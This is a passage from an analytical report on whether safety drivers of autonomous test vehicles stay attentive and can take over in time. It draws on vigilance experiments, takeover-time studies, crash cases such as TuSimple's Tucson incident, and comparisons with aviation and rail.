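|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, if the watcher has become more cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Later, if the watcher perceives less | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |

In many experiments, the decline in detections came from a growing reluctance to report signals, perhaps because people learned how rare the signals were. People's ability to detect signals seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, such as picking out faint signals that arrive at a fast pace.

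For a safety driver, a false alarm is an unnecessary takeover. A driver who has seen the car brake for a thousand cyclists may wait slightly longer before braking for the next one, and being well rested won't prevent this. Employers encourage the same delay when they ask drivers to take over less readily to improve takeover data.

### Checking a machine that is also watching

Participants in the clock test watched for the signal alone, whereas a safety driver watches alongside software that handles nearly everything. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied a situation closer to the driver's in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people took part in a flight simulation on a personal computer, in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch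 any malfunctions the routine missed.

For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures. But when monitoring was the only task, people monitored very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability.

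That last result helps defenders of safety drivers, since it suggests that a driver with nothing else to do may keep checking. It also counts against giving the driver a second job, as Uber did when it removed the crew member who recorded events. The rest of the experiment complicates Templeton's idea that crude software keeps people alert. Participants became complacent when the automation's failure rate was constant, and for some of them it was constantly high. Others kept checking because they didn't know how reliable the automation would be in the next ten minutes. A test car's reliability also changes with each software update, but over weeks, and the experiment didn't test whether such slow changes have the same effect.

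A safety driver may also go a whole shift with only one serious error to catch. Molloy and Parasuraman tested that case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). In some task conditions, people were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in a half-hour session than if it came early.

### Hazards that the automation cannot detect

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had participants watch the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated vehicle. Their detection rate fell steeply as the drive went on, and their reactions slowed. They also rated the work as demanding and distressing, so they were evidently not just relaxing.

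The team then ran a larger version with 60 licensed drivers (Rice University, 2019). The simulated car could not detect vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions or were intruding into its lane, so the participants had to spot them and distinguish them from vehicles that had stopped safely. Their success rate in the first ten minutes was close to 88% at best, and accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over the 40 minutes.

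Even at the start, participants missed about one hazard in eight. By Templeton's arithmetic, that would be just good enough for the old Google car, whose driver could miss one error in six, but far too many for the Waymo cars of 2017, whose drivers could miss only one in 54 by Shladover's figures. The simulator's miss rate is a poor guide to the miss rate on the road, though. Safety drivers may find it much easier to see that their own car is heading for a cyclist than to judge whether a stationary car is sticking out dangerously. On the other hand, the participants knew exactly which hazards to look for.

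Drivers lose vigilance when they drive manually, but Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, found that they lose more during automated driving. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a study on real roads with the same result. Researchers had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan manually and with the Level 2 system on. Vigilance fell further with the system on, though by amounts that differed significantly from car to car. The researchers attributed those differences to how each maker had designed its system, which suggests that a company's choice of displays and controls can make supervision easier or harder.

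A test-track experiment in Stuttgart gave a more mixed result. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) recorded the brain activity of 23 adults who had never used an automated vehicle. Each participant spent 17 minutes driving a car manually, 17 supervising it in Level 2 mode and 17 riding in it in Level 3 mode, in which it would alert them if they had to take over. On a nine-point scale, participants rated themselves about 0.8 points sleepier at Level 3 than in manual driving, and their brain activity also suggested they were sleepier. The researchers found no significant difference between Level 2 supervision and manual driving.

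A safety driver has the Level 2 duty, so this is mildly encouraging. But the experiment measured sleepiness and mental workload, not missed hazards, and people on their first trip in a self-driving prototype may be too curious to get bored. The drives may also have been too short. Tran and Nayak (2021), in *Self-Driving Cars and Driver Alertness*, cite a study in which supervising a self-driving car caused passive fatigue, the tiredness of having too little to do, within 25 minutes and had made takeovers worse after 50 minutes.

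### Operators on eight Swedish shifts

Few researchers have measured professionals at work. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied all eight operators of a small automated bus service in Linköping, Sweden. The operators were bus drivers with an average of nearly 17 years' experience, and they had taken a four-day course on supervising the shuttles. The shuttles travelled at about 13 km/h on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a nearby suburb.

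In May 2021, the operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of one afternoon shift. The researchers then reviewed the video and judged where an operator should have looked at complex points on the route. Operators missed 21% of the appropriate looks to the left, 38% of those to the right and 58% of those to the rear.

The result is hard to dismiss because the operators were experienced professionals who knew that someone was recording their eyes. But it doesn't show that automation caused the missed looks, because the researchers didn't record the same people driving an ordinary bus along the same route. Some operators may also have relied partly on the shuttle's sensors, since the shuttle brakes sharply for whatever they detect, which would be reasonable except when the sensors missed something.

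For two months in 2023, the operators wore sleep trackers and rated their sleepiness before and after every shift. They had slept less than six hours before 27% of the shifts, but reported being sleepy on only 1%. A company that checks its drivers only for tiredness would probably have been satisfied with this group. Still, two of the eight said they became severely sleepy at least once a month while operating a bus, tram or shuttle.

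Immature software can evidently exhaust its supervisor through overwork, long before it is reliable enough to cause boredom. Fox and Martelaro (2025), in *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, observed and interviewed shuttle attendants in several American cities. At one site with complicated traffic, attendants had to take over frequently and said the work was mentally and physically tiring. Poor seats, a badly placed display and constant twisting to look around made it worse.

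### What safety drivers say about their own attention

The Chinese safety drivers interviewed by Chu and colleagues mostly denied that their minds wander. Twenty-four of the 26 said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it. Few reported that their attention faded, even over long periods, and some said it sharpened. One said there were too many unpredictable factors to relax, though another found the work so intensive that he was very tired by the end of the day.

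There are good reasons their experience might differ from that of people in a simulator. They worked on city streets, where something is always happening, and they had regular breaks. A crash could injure them, and eight said their company would punish or even dismiss them for an accident. But the threat of punishment also gave them a reason not to admit to daydreaming, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers may not have been fully open.

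Safety drivers may misjudge their own attention even when they answer frankly. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness of the traffic and their readiness to respond. They also recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually. The interviews are therefore good evidence that safety drivers work hard at paying attention, but much weaker evidence that they succeed.

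Other people in the same job have had lapses. The former Uber drivers described theirs to CityLab, and a camera recorded the Tempe driver's. In San Francisco in November 2025, a passenger caught the safety driver of a Tesla robotaxi repeatedly falling asleep during a ride and being woken by the car's attention alerts, according to EV Insider's *Zzz-Factor* (2025). A second rider backed up the account, but it comes from a minor website and concerns one person, so we can't infer from it how common sleeping is. It does show that an alert achieves little if the driver goes back to sleep and the car keeps driving.

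### Google's employees

The Google employees who dozed off or used their devices in the 2012 and 2013 freeway trials fall somewhere between laboratory volunteers and professionals. According to Axios, they had been told to pay attention.

In the figures from Favaro and colleagues, incautious behaviour appeared in 11% of the short sessions and 66% of the long ones. Some increase is expected because a longer session gives a person more time for at least one lapse. If the short sessions averaged 10 minutes and the long ones 40, and people were equally likely to lapse in every 10-minute stretch, about 37% of the long sessions (1 − 0.89⁴) would include a lapse. The actual figure was far higher, so behaviour probably did get worse with time, though these averages are guesses. People may also have picked up their phones more readily when they knew they had a long drive ahead.

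### Do volunteers tell us anything about professionals?

Defenders of safety drivers can reply that most of these experiments used untrained volunteers with nothing at stake, and some of the research supports them. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on vigilance in driving and found little in common between those experiments and the classic laboratory tasks that established the vigilance decrement. They also found major differences between simulator and on-road studies, and concluded that what vigilance consists of in real driving was still an open question.

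Not all laboratory tasks produce a decline either. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched complex displays with between 6 and 36 places where a signal might appear. Their performance barely fell, if at all, over several hours. A busy street is more like those displays than like a clock face, which may be why the Chinese drivers felt alert. But the participants missed many signals throughout, and a safety driver whose performance stays steady for an hour could likewise still miss too many hazards.

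Training and high stakes don't seem to remove the problem either. The wartime radar observers had both, and the Swedish operators were professionals with passengers on board. American soldiers who had to fire at pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops became slower to spot them over three hours of simulated sentry duty.

The defenders are right that the size of the decline in attention in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in a robotaxi, but it would be wrong to assume that pay and training eliminate it. The evidence for safety drivers is strongest on busy streets with software that still makes regular mistakes, and weakest on quiet roads with software that rarely makes them.

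### Breaks and sleep

Mackworth found that his participants did better when they worked for shorter periods and took breaks. But if the vigilance decrement is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, the industry's common limit of two hours at the wheel may prevent exhaustion while doing little about the decrement. The researchers who tested the sentries recommended an hour or less. The Chinese drivers' typical one-hour stint meets that standard, but an hour is still much longer than the decline takes in the laboratory.

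Lack of sleep is easier to fix. In one simulated radar task, people detected every target after 6 hours awake but only 70% after 66 hours. In another experiment, people who went 40 hours without sleep returned to normal after four hours of sleep, and those who went 64 hours needed eight. Few safety drivers are likely to be that tired, and the Swedish figures suggest that a rested operator can still fail to look.

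### Practice and feedback

People also detect more signals when they get feedback on their performance, or when they train on a task with frequent signals before moving to one where signals are rare. The second finding supports the industry's practice of injecting faults on the test track. A driver who has recently dealt with dozens of staged errors may expect more errors on the road and so brake sooner.

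The most impressive result in the review is from a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider. After several hundred practice trials, participants detected certain signals almost automatically, and their performance on them stayed steady for the whole session. A company could drill drivers this way to brake when a pedestrian steps out. It is harder to see how it could drill them for errors no one has seen before, and finding those errors is a large part of the reason for testing on public roads.

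Tran and Nayak cite a 2008 study in which drivers who had experienced automation failures during training regained control better than those who had not. They add that nobody knows whether such training reduces crashes on real roads. They also found inconclusive evidence on whether growing trust makes drivers less alert, so the claim that drivers become complacent over weeks or months rests more on drivers' accounts than on experiments.

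### A second watcher

Experiments have not consistently shown that pairs and teams miss fewer signals than one person, though they should if their members tend to miss different signals. Some found that teams detected more signals than people working alone, others found no benefit, and in at least one the team did worse.

A 1969 study by Klinger offers one possible explanation. A second person's presence improved a monitor's performance only when that person could see how well the monitor was doing. If this holds in a car, a colleague busy with a laptop may add little to the driver's alertness, while one who watches the road and notices each late reaction may add a lot. These studies used laboratory tasks, and some are more than sixty years old, so they justify testing two-person crews but not abandoning them.

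### Alerts and conversation

An alert can work only if the system recognises that the driver has stopped paying attention. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a study in which researchers tried to detect distraction from drivers' glances and the car's movement. When the driver was not distracted, their four algorithms judged the driver's state correctly only about half the time. When distraction was high, one algorithm's accuracy fell to 30%. Commercial systems may do better, but a company should test its own before relying on it.

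Researchers have also tried to stop drivers' attention from drifting in the first place. Trivia games on the windscreen can make supervision less monotonous, but Tran and Nayak warn that an interesting game may become a distraction. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2025) describes a test-track study in which 40 people rode with a talking assistant based on a language model, and users found it helpful against passive fatigue. This doesn't show that they spotted more hazards, especially since people are bad at judging their own alertness. Brief whiffs of peppermint have raised detection rates in the laboratory, although participants found the task no less demanding.

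### Counting the errors that drivers miss

None of these studies counted the software errors that professional safety drivers missed on public roads. The Swedish researchers came closest, but they counted looks that drivers failed to make, most of which are harmless. None of the studies followed the same drivers for months to see whether they caught fewer errors as they got used to the car.

A company with a large test fleet could find out whether its safety drivers keep watching, because it already has recordings of every drive. Reviewers, or a later version of the software, could search the recordings for moments when the car made a dangerous error and check whether the driver responded. They would have to include errors that caused no harm.

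The amount of driving needed is large but not impossible. If a driver catches all n independent errors that reviewers examine, they can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. (This comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, where p is the miss rate.) To show that drivers miss fewer than one error in 54, a company would need about 162 errors without a miss. At one critical event every 5,600 miles, as Shladover estimated for Waymo in 2017, that would take roughly 900,000 miles. The Uber car needed help every 13 miles and its standard was one miss in 38,000, so the same test would take about 114,000 errors and 1.5 million miles. Any misses would raise these totals.

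A figure for whole shifts would still hide any decline within them. To show that drivers are good enough in the second hour of a stint, the company would need data on that many errors from second hours alone.

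## Can an attentive person act in time?

A safety driver who never looks away still needs time to notice that the car has made an error, choose a response and carry it out. The time available depends on when the error becomes visible.

### Deriving the time budget

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in v²/2a. Suppose a test car is approaching a stopped lorry at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. If the software normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it starts braking about 67 metres from the lorry. A person braking hard, at 7 m/s², needs only about 29 metres to stop.

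Until the 67-metre point, the car drives in the same way whether or not it has detected the lorry. A driver who can tell that it has erred only when it fails to start braking has the remaining 38 metres in which to respond, and the car covers them in 1.9 seconds. (By coincidence, a driver in Tempe would have had the same 1.9 seconds after the car reached the straight.)

If the car is travelling at speed v, the software normally brakes at a rate c and the driver can brake at a rate d, the time budget is (v/2) × (1/c − 1/d). Software that brakes later and harder, at 5 m/s², starts braking 40 metres from the lorry and leaves the driver 11 metres, or about 0.6 seconds, to react. Two cars that detect obstacles equally well can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to supervise.

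| Speed | Car normally brakes at 3 m/s², driver at 7 | Car at 3, driver at 5 | Car at 5, driver at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 1.0 s | 0.7 s | 0.3 s |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 1.9 s | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 2.9 s | 2.0 s | 0.9 s |

The budget grows with speed because a faster car has to start braking much further from a hazard. Fast driving is still no safer to supervise, since many hazards appear suddenly. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, a driver who responds without waiting for the car has 0.6 seconds to start braking hard at 20 m/s, but 3.3 seconds at 10 m/s. Slowing down helps a great deal, but a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake loses most of the benefit, because at 10 m/s only one second is left after the car misses its usual braking point.

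These figures overstate the time the driver has, because they assume that the car always starts braking at the same point and that the driver notices immediately when it doesn't. If the car's usual braking varies between 2.5 and 3.5 m/s², the driver can't be sure of an error until the lorry is 57 metres away, which cuts the available time to 1.4 seconds. If the brakes take 0.4 seconds to reach full force, the driver loses roughly another 0.2 seconds.

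Drivers may also brake less hard than 7 m/s². Wang and Zhou (2026) studied takeovers on real roads by people using Level 2 systems in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. When the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, the median peak braking in the three seconds after the takeover was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of drivers exceeded 5 m/s². Some of them probably did not need to brake harder, and a safety driver who had practised emergency stops would be better able to reach 7 m/s².

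A takeover that misses the deadline can still make the crash less severe. A driver who has 1.9 seconds to start braking hard but takes 2.5 hits the lorry at about 29 mph, down from 45.

### What takeover studies measure

Most research on takeover times concerns Level 3 cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the time from the car's takeover request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually identify that input by a turn of the steering wheel or pressure on the brake pedal.

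One analysis in the review, covering 520 cases, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with case averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers.

A driver who took 1.14 seconds would stop before the lorry if the car normally braked at 3 m/s², but not if it normally braked at 5 m/s². A driver who took 2.72 seconds would hit the lorry at about 34 mph even if the car normally braked at 3 m/s². A sizeable minority of drivers need much longer than average to take over.

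Drivers can be slow to take over even when they have nothing else to do. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Safety drivers with their hands near the wheel should be faster, but they too have to take in the traffic around them before they can steer safely.

Researchers who tested different warning times recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated from a set of these studies that drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to respond and that the recommended times left another 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre. The recommendations cover comfort as well as safety, so an emergency stop needs less time, but the total of 8.65 seconds is more than four times the 1.9 seconds in the lorry example.

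Studies with an alarm also make takeovers look easier than they are in road testing. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), 57 people each completed nine simulated drives. Between 30 and 60 seconds into each drive, the car beeped three times and displayed a warning, seven seconds before it would have reached a crash on the road ahead. Participants had instructions to take over immediately.

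The participants therefore knew that something would go wrong within a minute, and beeps signalled when. Timing began at the alarm, so the results leave out the time a person needs to notice an error unaided. A safety driver may wait weeks for a dangerous error and then get no alarm. However, participants in such studies are often busy with another task when the alarm sounds, as some were here, while a safety driver should already be watching the road.

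### Errors without an alarm

Researchers call an error that triggers no alert a silent failure. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had 20 people supervise a simulated car as it steered round a bend at about 18 mph. At some point in each 15-second trial the car began to drift, sometimes quickly and sometimes almost imperceptibly. The participants had to pull a paddle behind the steering wheel and steer back. The car left the road in only 0.25% of trials.

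Earlier laboratory studies had found that people respond to silent steering failures within one or two seconds when the need to act is obvious. But the participants in Leeds, like those in many alarm studies, were expecting a failure. Mole and colleagues used their results to predict what would happen if a car stopped turning partway round a typical British bend. It would leave its lane in 1.6 seconds on a rural road at 60 mph, or 2.7 seconds on a motorway at 70 mph. If surprise slowed drivers by one second, the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of such failures.

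That figure is a prediction, but a plausible one. In the lane-keeping experiment from *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. There is still little direct evidence. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* notes a lack of basic data on how drivers react to errors by partial automation, particularly in bends and when the car brakes for no reason.

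The Leeds research also found that when a failure left people an extra second to respond, they took about 0.64 seconds longer, so their safety margin grew by only 0.36 seconds. Making errors develop more slowly therefore helps less than one might expect. The same person's responses also varied more from trial to trial than average responses varied between people, so a company that hires only people with fast reactions will still get some slow takeovers from them.

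*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a newer simulator study from Leeds, comes closer to testing whether attention is enough. The researchers recorded where 48 drivers looked on an urban road. In some drives they controlled the car themselves, and in others they supervised a system that steered and controlled the speed. Some hazards required action, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or an oncoming car turning across their path.

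The drivers looked at these hazards just as early when supervising as when driving manually, but they acted 0.6 to 1.05 seconds later. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, for example, manual drivers typically reacted 0.6 seconds before the pedestrian became a danger, while supervising drivers reacted 0.4 seconds afterwards, with at most two seconds before a collision.

The participants had no good reason to wait for the car to deal with the pedestrian, because Lee and colleagues had told them that it couldn't detect hazards. Part of the delay may come from moving their hands and feet back to the controls. They also had instructions to keep the automation on as much as possible, which resembles the pressure on a test driver not to interrupt the software. At 20 m/s, a one-second delay would use up more than half of the 1.9 seconds available.

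Pedestrians may be especially hard for a supervisor to handle. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad et al., 2026) compared takeovers for pedestrians with takeovers for a stationary crash scene while some drivers talked or did a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the extra task did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. So even a driver who is only watching would find some hazards much harder to handle than others.

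The danger continues after the driver's first input, when most studies stop measuring. In 2,031 of the real-world takeovers that Wang and Zhou analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time left before a collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time left was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. The recordings come from owners' cars and don't show where the drivers were looking, so professional safety drivers may do better, but their brakes will also need time to slow the car.

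### Watching the hazard and waiting for the car

An alert driver may have enough time and still not use it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied 106 Volvo employees, none of them test drivers, on a test track. Each supervised a car that followed another vehicle for half an hour at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The vehicle in front then swerved round an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the test car would reach it. For 76 participants, the test car did nothing to avoid the obstacle, and 21 of them (28%) hit it.

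Drivers had enough time to react, though not much. The car was 58 metres from the obstacle and could have stopped in 27 metres by braking at 7 m/s², so a driver had about 1.6 seconds to start braking and somewhat longer to start steering. The obstacle had also been briefly visible from a bend 14 seconds before the car reached it, and the other 55 drivers avoided it.

The car's reminders to watch the road worked. About 15 of the 21 participants who crashed never looked away during the last five seconds, so inattention that a camera can detect doesn't explain most of the crashes. Glances away probably contributed to some of the others. In the final experiment, 38% of those who crashed looked away during those five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash.

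Better instructions and reminders to hold the wheel did not solve the problem either. Before the final experiment, 60 participants received training that explicitly warned them that the car would not detect objects on the road, but 16 still crashed. Half of the 60 also got reminders to hold the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who got no reminders.

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had wrongly expected the car to act. These drivers rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Several said they had thought the car would brake and realised too late that it wouldn't. So a driver can see and recognise an obstacle, have a foot ready, and still do nothing because they wrongly expect the software to respond.

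A single visible error may not correct that expectation. In one of the experiments, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the rubbish bag, and 5 of the 16 drivers still hit the bag.

The 28% is not an estimate of how often safety drivers fail to act, because the participants knew they were in a study on an empty track with staff in the car, and some thought hitting the object would probably not be dangerous. Safety drivers know that the software is unfinished and that stopping it is their job. But they also see it brake correctly for months, and half an hour of good driving was enough to outweigh the warnings the Volvo employees had received.

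### When the driver acts and the vehicle still crashes

On 6 April 2022, a lorry fitted with TuSimple's self-driving system was travelling at 65 mph on a motorway in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer on board. They tried to engage the system before its computer was ready, and the lorry veered left across the motorway into a concrete barrier. It had carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old, according to an internal company report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022).

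TuSimple told regulators that the safety driver took over the steering and prevented a worse crash, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). The lorry swerved into a barrier, which scuffed a tyre and damaged a radar unit, but nobody was hurt. The driver had just tried to engage the system, so was presumably alert, and a sudden swerve is much easier to notice than a failure to brake. Even in these favourable conditions, the driver couldn't steer back in time to avoid the barrier.

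The company first blamed human error. The crew did err in engaging the system, but not in taking over from it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that common safeguards would have prevented the crash. The system should have been impossible to engage before it was ready, should have ignored any command more than a few hundredths of a second old, and should never have turned so sharply at that speed. TuSimple later acknowledged that its computer system and the driver were both responsible, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. TuSimple (2023) announced that the federal investigation had ended without penalties.

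Safety drivers at the company had also complained that turning the steering wheel didn't always switch the system off, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper. It is not clear that this happened in Tucson. But a driver who has to struggle with the system for control loses some of the time available to act, however quickly they react.

A safety driver's takeover contributed to a Waymo car's collision with a motorcycle in October 2018. The car was driving itself in Mountain View, California, when another car began moving into its lane from the left. The safety driver took control and steered right, hitting a motorcycle that was coming up from behind to overtake. The collision injured the rider. Waymo said that the driver had not seen the motorcycle and that, in its simulation, the software would have avoided the crash by slowing down and adjusting its position within the lane.

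Waymo had an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, because the car's sensors, unlike a person's eyes, cover every direction at once. The driver was watching the road and reacted quickly, but to only one of the two hazards. A driver needs time to check the next lane before swerving, and a second or two is hardly enough. Braking in lane is often the better response to train for, although it can cause a collision if another vehicle is close behind.

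### A stop button in the passenger seat

A safety monitor with only a stop button, like those Tesla used in Austin, can't make the Waymo driver's mistake, but also can't correct a swerve like the one in Tucson because the button can't steer the vehicle back into its lane.

For a missed obstacle, the time the monitor has to react depends on how hard the car brakes when the monitor presses the button. If it brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it needs the full 67 metres to stop, so a monitor who waits for the car to miss its braking point has no time. Braking at 5 m/s² gives the monitor 1.3 seconds, and braking at 7 m/s² gives the full 1.9.

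A person with a finger resting on a button might respond faster than one who has to move a foot to a pedal. But a driver with a pedal can slow down slightly while working out what the car is doing. If the button can only stop the car completely, the monitor has a reason to wait until they are certain of an error, since every unnecessary press leaves the car stationary in traffic. The button also has to work when the driving software doesn't, so engineers should connect it to the brakes without going through that software.

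### Taking over early or late

Defenders of safety drivers can reply that a good driver takes over as soon as the car gets closer to a hazard than they would have allowed if they were driving, much as Argo AI's "no heroes" policy required. Someone who normally brakes at a gentle 2 m/s² would start braking 100 metres from the lorry. That would leave 3.6 seconds before hard braking became necessary, almost twice as long as if they had waited for the software to miss its braking point.

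Taking over early works well for hazards that a driver can see well in advance, but it makes the test less informative. Suppose the software fails to brake for one stopped lorry in 1,000. A driver who always takes over at 100 metres prevents that crash, but also interrupts the 999 approaches in which the car would have stopped.

Unnecessary takeovers can also cause crashes. If more than about one in 1,000 caused a crash as serious as the one they were meant to prevent, the policy would do more harm than good. Gentle braking on a clear road is surely much safer than that, but a sudden lane change in heavy traffic may not be.

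Engineers can recover some of the lost information. If the car records what it has detected and what it plans to do, they can check whether it had identified the lorry and was going to brake. If it wasn't going to brake, the driver has exposed a serious error without a close call. Engineers can also simulate the next few seconds, which is easier than simulating a whole drive because the scene has less time to diverge from what happened. Simulation works well for a stopped lorry, but less well for a merge, where other drivers respond to the car.

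Showing the plan to the safety driver would be better still. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites research in which projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers after silent failures. A driver who could see from 100 metres away that the car had no plan to stop could take over early without interrupting the other 999 approaches. The display would have to be accurate and readable at a glance, or the driver would spend the extra time interpreting it.

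Neither early takeovers nor a display would help much when a child runs out from behind a parked van, or when a vehicle makes a sudden swerve that was not in its planned path. Those cases still call for lower speeds or independent automatic braking. Engineers can use a dummy on a closed track to test whether the software will brake at the last moment.

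## What aviation and rail show about people who supervise automation

Airline pilots spend much of their time supervising automation, and airline travel is extremely safe. Defenders of safety drivers can cite this as evidence that trained professionals can do the job. Critics cite crashes in which experienced pilots missed something in plain view or mishandled the aircraft after the autopilot switched off. Both arguments depend on how closely a cockpit resembles a test car. Railways are a second comparison, since automation also does much of the driving there.

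### How the jobs compare

| | Airliner | Metro train | Test car in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Often tens of seconds in cruise, less near the ground | Depends on how far ahead the driver can see | Often one to three seconds |
| Other things to avoid | Rarely more than one or two aircraft | Trains on the same track | Dozens of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Crew | Two pilots with separate duties | Usually one driver | One or two people |
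| Training and checks | Licence, training on each aircraft type, regular simulator checks | Training on the train and the line | Weeks or months, mostly as the company decides |
| Outside help | Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart | Signals keep trains apart | Nobody keeps other road users away |
| Backup equipment | Several copies of vital instruments and computers | Signalling that should stop trains if it fails | Varies by company |
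| Maturity of the automation | Approved before passengers fly, seldom changed | Approved before passengers ride, seldom changed | Unfinished and often updated |

Shladover compared aircraft with cars in Scientific American to explain why car software is so hard to build. An autopilot rarely has to deal with more than one or two other aircraft, and they are far enough away that it can take tens of seconds to decide what to do. An automated car has to track dozens of vehicles and obstacles and decide within fractions of a second. He wrote that verifying and validating software already accounts for half the cost of a new aircraft, and he expected the code for a car to be orders of magnitude more complex.

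He was comparing computers, but the person supervising the car must respond to the same traffic in the same amount of time. Software that is harder to verify also probably reaches the road with more undiscovered errors for that person to catch.

Najmedin Meshkati, who teaches aviation safety at the University of Southern California, said in Gottlieb's *When Robots Take the Wheel* (2018) that a pilot who has to take control may have thousands of feet of altitude and time for several attempts, while a driver may have a split second and one chance. In cruise flight, pilots can recover even from a long lapse. In October 2009, the two pilots of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 were out of contact with controllers for about an hour and 16 minutes and flew past their destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet, according to Plane & Pilot's *Monitoring What's Going On*. They turned back and landed safely.

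Safety drivers have one advantage over pilots. A driver who can't tell what the car is doing can usually brake to a halt within a few seconds, whereas pilots have to keep flying while they work out what has gone wrong.

The maturity of the software matters as much as the time available. In *Self Driving Safety Steps Into The Unknown*, Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, explains that aircraft software stays the same until its designers change it, and that airlines generally retrain pilots after anything more than a minimal change. Designers also test new software with pilots in simulators before an airline uses it. Safety drivers, by contrast, may get a new version with only a rough outline of what has changed.

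*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours come to underestimate the chance of an error. People are unlikely to trust an early prototype that much when it often needs help, so complacency in cockpits is a better guide to the late stages of a car's development than to the early ones.

Because of these differences, Antonello De Galicia, a safety engineer at Jaguar Land Rover who had worked at Airbus, called the two settings "not comparable" in Bigelow's *Learning by Deadly Example* (2021). That seems too strong, because pilots and drivers have the same limits on their attention, even though the machines and the time available differ greatly. Researchers have measured those limits far more carefully in pilots than in safety drivers.

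### Pilots who missed one callout in four

Airlines made monitoring a formal job after a crash in 1972. The crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 levelled off at 2,000 feet near Miami, switched on the autopilot and tried to find out why a landing-gear light hadn't come on. Six minutes passed before they noticed that the aircraft was descending, and it hit the Everglades seconds later. Airlines then divided the work between a "pilot flying", who controls the aircraft, and a "pilot monitoring", who watches for problems and must announce certain altitudes as the aircraft approaches them.

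In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested how well pilots monitor a flight. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown an average of 17,844 hours, in a full-motion simulator that airlines can use for training. Each acted as the monitoring pilot on two arrivals and one approach, which averaged about 16 minutes each, and had nine altitudes to call out. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about.

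The pilots missed 35 of the 142 scorable callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine callouts. Performance didn't decline significantly during a flight, so the misses aren't explained by the vigilance decrement, the drop in attention over time found in laboratory studies. The pilots rarely watched without interruption for long enough to tire.

Interruptions caused many of the missed callouts. Pilots made 42% of the callouts that came due while they were talking or operating equipment, compared with 82% when they were only monitoring. This is another reason not to make safety drivers take notes.

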